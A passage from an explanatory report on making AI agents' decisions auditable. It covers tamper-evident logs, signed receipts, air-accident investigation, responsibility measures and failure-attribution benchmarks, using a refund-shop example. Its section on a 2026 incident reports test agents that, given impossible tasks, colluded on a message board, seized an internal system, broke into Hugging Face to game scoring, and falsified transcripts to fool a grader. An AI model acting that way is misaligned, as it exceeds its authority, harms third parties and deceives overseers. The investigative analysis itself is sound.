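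The policy engine's verdict is much easier to reproduce. In Kaul and colleagues' design, an outsider checks the signatures on a receipt, fetches the rule versions listed on it and applies them again to the recorded action. If the result differs from the recorded verdict, something is wrong with the record or the engine. To allow this, the shop must keep every old version of its rules, and the engine must take the date as an input. If the engine read the computer's clock instead, a rerun in April would treat the kettle as too old for R1. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published results from their system.

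If the shop stored the model's replies, it can also feed them back into the surrounding software to check whether the software handled them correctly. If the same model version is still available, the shop can run the case again 100 times. Suppose the agent refused a customer, and only 3 of the 100 new runs end in refusal. The shop then knows that a refusal was unlikely, but it still doesn't know what went wrong in her case.

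### Making a changed entry visible

A log is a file that people with access can edit. For example, an employee who got a friend's late refund approved could try to hide it by changing the purchase date in entry 500 of 1,000.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a change to one digit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each code covers the entry and the code before it:

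code 1 = H(entry 1)

code 2 = H(entry 2, code 1)

code 3 = H(entry 3, code 2)

Each entry is stored with its code. When the employee changes the date in entry 500, the entry no longer produces its stored code, and anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch there.

But she could also recalculate codes 500 to 1,000, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Or she could delete the last 200 entries, and the first 800 would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents that work on genome design, acknowledges both weaknesses in its log, since the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. Giving an outsider the latest code and the number of entries at regular intervals makes both kinds of tampering detectable. If the shop's auditor receives code 1,000 on Friday evening, and the chain is rewritten over the weekend,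 its code 1,000 will not match the auditor's copy on Monday. Entries written after Friday's delivery remain unprotected until the next one.

Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash chains because an outsider can check a signature without relying on the system that produced the log. But an operator that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log just as easily, so a signed log still needs an outside party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that a log run by the operator may show tampering but doesn't by itself remove the need to trust the operator.

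These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of a system that checks each tool call against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. The whole step took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds.

### Proving one entry among a million

With a hash chain, the auditor can check entry 500 against code 1,000 only by recalculating everything in between, which also means reading other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the codes in pairs. With four entries it works like this:

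a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

The auditor already holds the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the shop gives her entry 3 and the codes d and e. She calculates c from the entry, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f. If the result matches the root she holds, entry 3 was in the log when the shop sent her that root, and nobody has changed the entry since.

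Doubling the number of entries adds one layer to the tree and one code to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 codes, or 640 bytes with the most common hash function. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed about 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has used such trees for years. Its logs can also prove that a newer root extends an older one, so anyone who kept the old root could detect that an operator had changed earlier entries.

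### A valid seal on a false record

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect an entry only after the software has written it. If the agent records a purchase date of 23 February when the kettle was bought in January, the tree proves that nobody has altered the false date. If the software never writes an entry, there is nothing to protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines several of these techniques for AI agents, therefore lists completeness as a non-goal.

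In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. They added a hash chain to aider, a program that runs a coding agent and records what the agent does, then altered aider so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

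The same study contains one of the few measurements of how complete agents' logs are in practice. The researchers ran coding agents in a sandbox that recorded everything passing between the agent software and the model, then compared that record with the agents' own logs. Of 365 logs that nobody had tampered with, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, a widely used program that accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The logs looked orderly, so a reader had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the rate may be quite different for an agent that handles refunds.

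Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other 13 had nothing comparable. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same classification for 15 of the 16, but no person checked the results.

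Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records, the most reliable AI reader spotted 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another AI reader spotted 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, spotted 37%.

Comparing each record with the ledger worked far better. When all the comparison rules were fixed in advance, the software caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. In an earlier test, the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand would have left 37 of 115 clean records flagged. An AI attacker with access to the rules beat the check in all 35 attempts by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line fix stopped this but caused a few false alarms.

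The ledger works because someone other than the agent software writes it. It has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the agent software told the model that a failed test had passed, so the record and the model's messages contained the same falsehood. Only the ledger's entry for how the test program ended exposed it. A shop that issues refunds already has something similar, because the payment service and the order system keep their own records. To find missing entries, the shop has to look up each recorded refund at the payment service and each payment in the decision records.

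Numbering the entries in a record also helps reveal gaps. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about AI agents, places observers at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool, sends a message, writes to its memory or hands over a task. Each observer numbers its entries, so a jump from 1042 to 1044 shows that 1043 is missing. The numbering works only where an observer is present.

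### Receipts signed by the other side

A receipt is a signed statement about one action that its holder can check later. In Kaul and colleagues' design, the agent signs the receipt and the policy engine adds a signature that covers it, so changing the action or the verdict invalidates a signature. But if the shop runs both the agent and the policy engine, it could produce a new receipt with two valid signatures.

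Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the request should sign instead. For the £90 refund, the steps would be:

1. The agent sends the payment service its request, with a token that contains the shop's public encryption key.
2. The payment service checks the token and handles the request.
3. It signs a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the request and reply.
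4. It encrypts the contents so that only the shop can read them, and publishes the receipt in a public log built as a Merkle tree.
5. The shop finds its receipts in the log by a code derived from the token, then decrypts them and checks the signatures.

A faulty agent can't forge these receipts, because it doesn't have the payment service's key. In most of the rival schemes Figuera reviews, the signing key stays with the company that runs the agent or with a gateway that company controls. He acknowledges that his own scheme produces no receipt for an action that never reaches an outside service, that it fails if the service colludes with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. He has tested the speed of the cryptography but not a working deployment.

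The receipts also go to the agent's owner, which helps a shop that distrusts its own agent but not the customer. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a receipt that someone could forward, a QR code containing identifiers and a hash of the content. In its tests, 94% of the codes survived transmission through various channels. But checking a code requires a secret key that can also create receipts, so a customer would still depend on whoever holds the key to confirm that the code is genuine.

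### When another company holds the rest of the log

If the refund agent passes a payment to another company's agent, each company logs its own half. The shop's record may show that it handed over order 48213, while the payments company's record shows that it sent £90 under reference 7731. Unless one of them stored both numbers, an investigator has to match the records by time and amount, which may fail if ten £90 refunds went out in the same minute. The simplest solution is for the shop to create an identifier that every later system copies into its own log.

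In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, a firm claims that every attachment its agent emailed outside the firm in March had a person's prior approval. The evidence is in the agent's log, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway.

- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, so that email complied.
- For another, the agent logged a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the approval server has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the claim.
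- A third email has no shared identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its data. Nobody can tell whether that email complied.

An auditor would have to match every email that left through the gateway to confirm the claim, but one proven exception would refute it.

Often nobody planned for the records to be joined. Nian and colleagues point out that when people copy an agent's output into reports and support tickets, they lose the information about which agent wrote it. They describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that investigators can identify which agent wrote it. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, its agent-level accuracy was only 21 to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The technique might help in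 a dispute between two companies, but it can't replace a shared identifier.

### Who was driving?

Car regulators have dealt with a narrow version of the hand-over problem. When a car that can drive itself on some roads crashes, the first question is whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It requires a recorder that logs when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date, the time to within a second, the reason if there is one, and a way to identify the software version.

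This recorder doesn't store video or what the system perceived, and a separate device covers speed and braking around a crash. Its few entries can still help decide who was responsible. Suppose the driver grabbed the wheel one second before the collision. If the record showed only who was in control at impact, he would be blamed. If it also shows that the system never asked him to take over, he has a good defence. Because the timestamps are accurate only to one second, the order of events in a fast crash could still be unclear.

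The refund shop has the same need when an employee takes over conversations from the agent late in the day. If she finds a refund the agent promised but did not pay, the record should show who was handling the case when the customer received the promise. An entry at each change of control, with the time, the reason and the unfinished steps, would take little storage.

### How much of the process to record

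An accurate record of individual decisions can still leave out where an error came from. Researchers studying accountable software have gradually asked organisations to keep a wider range of information.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes how an organisation can show that it applied a fixed policy without publishing all of it. Suppose the shop has a secret fraud rule. On 1 March it joins the text of the rule to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the resulting code, which cryptographers call a commitment. If a customer sues in June, the shop gives the judge the rule and the random number, and the judge recalculates the code. A match proves that the shop hasn't rewritten the rule since March. To show that it applied the rule to this customer, the shop can use a zero-knowledge proof. This lets anyone check that the committed rule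 gives "refuse" on the customer's facts, which the shop must also have committed to, without seeing the rule or the facts. The method suits rules like R1, R2 and R3, but a proof covering a whole language model takes far more computation than running the model.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that such tools can't prevent discriminatory outcomes on their own, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. That seems right, since a proof could confirm that the shop refused 200 customers under the rule it had committed to, even if the rule singled out addresses in one part of the city. The proof would at least prevent the shop from inventing a more acceptable rule later to justify the refusals.

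In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) took a wider view based on English administrative law, in which courts examine how an authority reached a decision as well as the decision itself. They argue that organisations should keep targeted records of the whole process, including how a system was commissioned, how its training data was chosen, how it was tested, and what happened to people afterwards, so that the appropriate forum can review any part of it. They call this reviewability. One obstacle they identify is "unwitting opacity", where the people in charge never think to record something that later turns out to matter. If an employee mistyped the 30 days in R1, a perfect record of each refund would show only that the engine applied the wrong number. To find her mistake, the shop needs a record of who changed R1, when, and who tested the change.

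Recent work on agents, including that of Nian and colleagues, adds the steps between request and result to the record, such as retries and blocked attempts. If an agent's first email was blocked and it then sent a reworded version, a record of only the final email would hide a possible attempt to get around the rule that blocked the first.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A shop that records everything will accumulate customers' messages, card details and purchases, and will be able to time how long its manager takes over each approval. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a fraudster who could read the shop's fraud rule would stay below its threshold. But secrecy can also shut out people with a fair complaint. Cobbe and colleagues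 mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system was a third party's intellectual property.

Recording more doesn't always increase accountability. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an organisation can overwhelm a forum with irrelevant detail, deliberately or through carelessness. A customer would learn less from 40 pages of tool calls than from the nine fields in the refund record.

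One approach is to give different people different views of the same record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that auditors need permissions and policy versions, while someone affected by an action may need only the action itself, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. All the views should carry the same identifier so that the affected person's view can't diverge from the auditor's.

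For sensitive fields, the shop can put a commitment in the log and keep the contents elsewhere, to be revealed only if a court orders it. The commitment must include the random number, because there are so few plausible refund amounts that anyone could otherwise hash them all and look for a match. The shop can also delete the contents later. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and erases them when the retention period ends, while the hash chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed, but nobody can read its contents.

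Deleting a customer's message protects their privacy, but the shop then can't show whether the agent misread it. German law has a compromise for automated cars. The car stores its position and the time at each change of control, and the data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. A shop could similarly delete messages after a fixed period but keep those from disputed refunds. This works only if customers complain in time, and those who never learn that an agent decided their case are the least likely to. The short decision record, without the messages, contains much less private information, so the shop has a better case for keeping it for as long as a customer can still sue.

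## How well can investigators establish what went wrong?

A complete and untampered record shows every step that led to a wrong decision, but not which step caused it. When the refund shop paid £90 to a fraudster, more than one thing may have gone wrong, such as a developer's update that stopped comparing names and an odd instruction in the fraudster's message. Someone has to work out which of these contributed to the payment. The shop knows its own systems best, but it also has a stake in the answer.

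### After a plane crash

Aviation has had a system for investigating accidents since the 1950s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The country where a plane crashes must open an investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. Boeing's engineers can therefore help examine a Boeing crash, but they don't run the investigation. The authority in charge must be independent and have unhampered access to the wreckage and flight recorders.

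Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. Both can survive a crash, but someone still has to preserve the recordings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder within its two-hour limit, and it recorded over the event.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators look for causes and recommend changes, but they don't assign blame or liability, and they must work separately from any court or regulator that does. Authorities may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless they decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

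The main argument for this separation is that investigators depend on what people tell them. A pilot who misread a display may be the only person who knows it, and if his statement could convict him, his lawyer will advise him to say nothing. The separation also changes the questions investigators ask. A search for blame can stop at the first person who broke a rule, but prevention requires finding out why the display was easy to misread. At the shop, the employee who typed 300 days instead of 30 into R1 is more likely to admit it early if doing so won't get her fired. An investigator can then ask why the form accepted 300. It is hard to measure how much more people say under this protection, and the case for it rests mostly on the industry's long experience.

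This limits accountability. In Bovens's terms, an air accident investigation supplies information and much debate, but no consequences. A family can read why a relative died and still have to prove it in court. American law makes this harder by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in lawsuits for damages. English law is less strict. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal let a family use the official report on a fatal biplane crash as evidence against the pilot. In 2015 a Scottish judge ordered British investigators to give prosecutors the recordings from a helicopter crash that had killed four people.

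Countries can separate accident investigation from blame because courts, regulators and employers can still act on the same accident. If a shop held a no-blame review and then closed the matter, it would learn something, but nobody would be accountable to the customer.

### Eleven votes

Investigators and courts usually test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. For example, if a fraudster would have got £90 even with the old version of the software, the developer's update didn't cause the loss.

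This test fails when there were more than enough causes. Suppose the shop's eleven owners vote 11–0 to remove the daily limit in R3, and a fraudster then takes £5,000. If any one owner had voted against, the motion would still have passed 10–1. By this test, none of the owners caused the decision, which can't be right.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a solution in 2004. They ask how many other things would have to change before this person's choice became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, then

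degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 vote, five other owners would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one owner's vote could decide the result. So k is 5 and each owner's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the real vote was 6–5, any member of the majority could have reversed it alone, so for them k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. The five who voted against have a degree of 0. In an 8–3 vote, each of the eight has a degree of 1/3.

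These numbers add up to 11/6 after the unanimous vote and to 6 after the close one, so they are not shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom requires a total of exactly 1. Chockler and Halpern's version seems closer to how people think about such cases, because an owner who cast one of six deciding votes can't claim that only a sixth of the decision was hers.

The measure also handles overlapping faults. Suppose a customer bought a kettle 20 days ago. An employee has mistyped R1's 30-day limit as 14 days, and the agent misreads the purchase as 40 days old. Correcting only the rule does not change the refusal, because 40 is more than 30. Correcting only the date does not change it either, because 20 is more than 14. Correcting one fault changes the outcome only if the other is also corrected, so k is 1 and each fault gets 1/2. An investigator who tested only one correction at a time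 would have found neither fault responsible.

But the number doesn't measure whether anyone breached a duty. If the customer hadn't asked for a refund, the shop wouldn't have refused her, so the formula gives her request a degree of responsibility of 1, even though she did nothing wrong. The formula treats her request and the employee's typing error alike. Distinguishing them requires a rule about what each person was supposed to do.

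The degree of responsibility also leaves out what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

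The result depends on what the investigator treats as changeable. If she lists the agent's steps and the manager's click but not the design of the approval screen, she can't assign any responsibility to the screen's designer. All five votes in the owners' example also count the same, although one colleague may be much easier to persuade than another.

### Which of three agents made the mistake?

The shop might replace its refund agent with three agents: a reader that finds the purchase date, a checker that applies R1, and a writer that answers the customer. Suppose the reader takes the date from an earlier order. The checker correctly finds that this date is more than 30 days ago, and the writer sends a refusal. The customer sees the error in the letter, but the reader made it. Researchers call the task of automatically tracing such an error to its source "failure attribution".

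Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other. For each run, the benchmark names the agent responsible and the decisive step, which the paper defines by a counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is decisive if

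Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

The steps before the mistake stay the same, and the later steps change "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

Read literally, this definition can blame a harmless mistake. Suppose the reader misspells the customer's name and then takes the wrong date. Correcting the name and everything after it would also produce a refund, so the harmless misspelling would count as the cause because it came first. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the position in its title that somebody has to carry out such a rerun before blaming a failure on an agent's history. A single rerun isn't enough, because an agent that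 refuses a customer in only 3 of 100 runs will probably grant the refund next time whatever the investigator corrects. She has to compare success rates with and without the correction.

Three experts labeled the 184 runs in Who&When by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

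Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* that random guessing would score 23.7% and 14.4%, so the models did no better than guessing at identifying the step.

### Why the step is harder to find

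The faulty step is harder to identify than the faulty agent partly because there are more steps to choose from. If three agents take turns for 30 steps, there are three possible agents and 30 possible steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but choose the wrong one of its turns. Long runs make the step even harder to identify, because more steps separate the mistake from its visible effect.

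The decisive step also tends to look harmless. In one run that Ge and colleagues examined, a web search at step 3 used an inaccurate description, and every later step relied on the wrong results. The language model that read the log attributed the failure to step 11, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appeared. In the shop, the reader's note "purchased 3 January" would look like any other date.

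Their own method, FAMAS, doesn't rely on reading. It runs the failed task 20 more times and checks which steps turn up mainly in failures. The core of its score, which comes from ordinary software debugging, is

score = ½ × (f/F + f/(f + s))

F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the step, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the shop's three agents fail in 12 of 20 runs.

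| Step | Failed runs with it (of 12) | Successful runs with it (of 8) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader opens the customer's account | 12 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Reader uses the date of an earlier order | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Writer sends a refusal | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

The score correctly ranks the wrong date above the harmless step of opening the account. But it ranks the refusal letter highest, because the letter is a symptom of the failure and appears every time the failure occurs. FAMAS adds weights for how often each agent and step occurs, which can change the order, but the evidence is still a correlation. To show that the date was the cause, investigators have to correct it and rerun the case.

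FAMAS identified the agent responsible for the failure in 57.6% of the Who&When runs and the step that caused it in 29.4%. This is an improvement, but FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure and needs a working copy of the system, which an outside investigator may not have.

### The 2026 results

Newer methods train a model specifically for the task. Jin and colleagues run the log through a language model, then train a second, smaller model to pick out the step where the failure began from the first model's internal activations. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method chose the right step. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the logs one step at a time without special training.

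| Failed runs | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast | Did ReCast train on runs from the same collection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, generated systems | 16 | 32 | 45 | No |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 6 | 19 | 33 | No |
| TraceElephant, generated systems | 13 | 29 | 36 | No |
| TraceElephant, hand-built system | 6 | 16 | 27 | No |
| AFTraj-2K | 11 | 54 | 84 | Yes |
| Who&When Pro | 26 | 64 | 91 | Yes |

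The 91% figure is the most likely to mislead. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains thousands of failed runs produced by injecting known errors. This solves the labelling problem, because nobody has to spend half an hour per run debating which step was the decisive error. *AgenTracer* (2025), which builds training data in a similar way, explains that if a successful run fails after someone inserts an error, the inserted step is the decisive error by definition.

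However, an inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one, and ReCast had learned from thousands of other examples inserted in the same way. On unfamiliar collections, it found the step in 27 to 45% of runs, which is the better guide to what a shop could expect from a real failure. The data also needs careful handling. *BLADE* (2026), another attribution method, was tested only after its developers removed information about how the benchmark was made, because that information revealed where the errors were. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

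ReCast hasn't clearly overtaken the older method, FAMAS, everywhere either. On the 58 runs of the hand-built system in Who&When, FAMAS found the right step in 41.4%, compared with 33.3% for ReCast. Jin and colleagues didn't include FAMAS in their comparison, so the two results come from separate experiments. Still, running a case again probably reveals things that reading the log can't.

These tools are more useful for deciding where a person should look first. In *DeFA*'s tests on Who&When, models reading step by step found the exact step in only 22 to 27% of runs, but came within three steps of it in about 60%. *AgentRx* (2026) also outputs the constraint that the agent broke at the critical step, such as a company policy. An auditor can check that claim against the record, which she can't do with a step number alone.

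### What "the responsible agent" means

In all this research, the responsible agent is a piece of software. If the reader used the wrong date, the benchmark's answer is "the reader, step 4". The data don't include the head of customer service, who answers for refunds, or the developer who wrote the reader's instructions. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's own actions as possible causes, so if the reader went wrong because the order system listed two orders under one number, the method would still have to attribute the error to an agent.

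Choosing the earliest mistake also leaves out the people and programs that could have caught it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all runs) no agent acted on it. For example, the shop's checker might have seen that the order was for a toaster and ignored it. If acting on it would have saved the refund, the checker's omission was as decisive as the reader's mistake, and Chockler and Halpern would give each a degree of responsibility of 1. For a shop that wants to prevent the next failure, the missing check may be the more useful finding.

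### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed are the most detailed yet of a failure involving many agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address and the same outside account. The two companies identified the source of the intrusion by matching identifiers in their separate records.

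An earlier alert, on 27 June, led staff to agents that were using an internal system to exchange messages, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July staff found that agents had taken control of that system. They repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is uncertain whether stopping the test in June would have prevented the intrusion, because the runs that carried it out started later.

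Several groups investigated. OpenAI (2026) announced that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done. CrowdStrike supported OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps experts' findings confidential. Hugging Face published its own technical account. OpenAI also invited outside organisations to investigate, namely METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026).

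METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They worked from two main records:

- a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, which contained over 70,000 messages and files
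- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought

The second record grew during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to match them to transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set by searching for any agent that had used the board. The investigators now believe they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check needs only two records of the same events, such as the shop's payments and its decision records.

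METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and looked for ways to cheat. Their motive is less settled. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring software worked.

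### What stayed uncertain

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls they had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators found no agent that had rewritten its earlier history, but they couldn't rule it out. The transcripts weren't protected from the agents in the way that a flight recorder's memory is protected from pilots. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to delete or edit entries.

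Most transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the account of what the agents intended, since people could check the counts against the records.

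The investigation also had much less independence than Annex 13 requires.

| | Air accident under Annex 13 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The investigating authority decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed seven questions |
| Evidence | Unhampered access to wreckage and recorders | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request |
| Testing | Investigators can examine and test the parts | No access to the main model |
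| Publication | The countries involved comment, and the authority publishes | OpenAI could remove any information that was not public |

OpenAI used its right to remove information, for example about how it had trained the main model. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting choices. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about this makes the report easier to judge. But unlike an air accident authority, they depend on companies' goodwill for access to future investigations.

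Investigators had no access to the model, which limits what anyone can conclude about causes. OpenAI had locked it away after the incident as a sensible precaution, so the investigators couldn't test whether the same agents would still attack if given solvable tasks or cut off from the board. Their explanation of how the impossible tasks led agents to the board is convincing, but it comes from reading what happened in a single incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases.

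The seven questions covered the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's safeguards or response. METR and Redwood therefore had no mandate to ask who let the test continue on 27 June, what that person knew, or whose duty it was to stop it. Safety investigations under Annex 13 also exclude such questions, but on the assumption that a court or regulator can take them up.

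## What should follow when a decision is found to be wrong?

Suppose an employee mistyped the 30 days in R1 as 14, so the refund agent refused a customer who asked for her money on day 20. An investigator has found the error, but the customer still doesn't have her £90. The shop has four possible remedies, but none of them fixes everything.

| Remedy | In this case | What remains if the shop stops there |
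| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the decision | Pay her the £90 | She has lost an afternoon and paid an overdraft fee |
| Compensate the person | Pay the fee and something for her time | The agent will refuse the next customer on day 20 |
| Repair the rule or system | Correct R1 and have a second person check future changes | Customers whom the agent has already refused are still out of pocket |
| Sanction the responsible party | A regulator fines the shop, or the owners discipline whoever skipped the check | Nobody has her money back, and R1 may still be wrong |

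A shop has a financial reason to reverse only the decisions people complain about. If it wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of £90 and 50 customers complain, it pays out £4,500 and keeps £85,500.

### Finding everyone the mistake affected

Some mistakes produce no complaints. Suppose version 3 of R1 mistakenly counted working days instead of calendar days. Thirty working days is about six weeks, so the agent paid customers who asked on day 35 or day 40, and none of them objected.

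Because every decision record includes the version of each rule, the shop can search for "R1, version 3". Suppose the search returns 1,400 decisions. A program then uses the purchase date in each record to recalculate the time since purchase in calendar days, and finds 60 refunds that R1 should have stopped. The shop could search by date instead, but only if every copy of its software changed version at the same moment, and at Knight Capital one of eight servers was not updated with the others.

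The program also has to recheck rules that depend on earlier decisions. On one of those days, the agent had paid out £960, including £180 that version 3 wrongly allowed, and then refused a valid £90 claim because it would have exceeded R3, the daily ceiling of £1,000. With the day's total corrected to £780, the claim fits under the ceiling. A program that rechecked only R1 would miss this mistaken refusal, because R1 allowed the claim under both versions.

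The same search works for a faulty version of the agent or its language model. The search can't find people who never asked for a refund because the shop's website told them they were too late. The shop would have to publicly announce the mistake to reach them.

The shop would do better to write off the 60 overpayments it found than to ask for the money back, because the customers did nothing wrong and have probably spent it.

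### Actions that nobody can undo

A database can cancel a half-finished set of changes as if they had never happened, but nobody can cancel an email that a customer has read. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long processes that they called sagas. The designer pairs each step with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For the refund agent, the pairs might look like this:

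| Step | Compensating action | What may not come back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark | Usually nothing |
| Pay £90 to a card | Ask the bank or the cardholder to return it | The money |
| Tell the customer that she has her refund | Send a correction | A decision she made on the strength of the first message |

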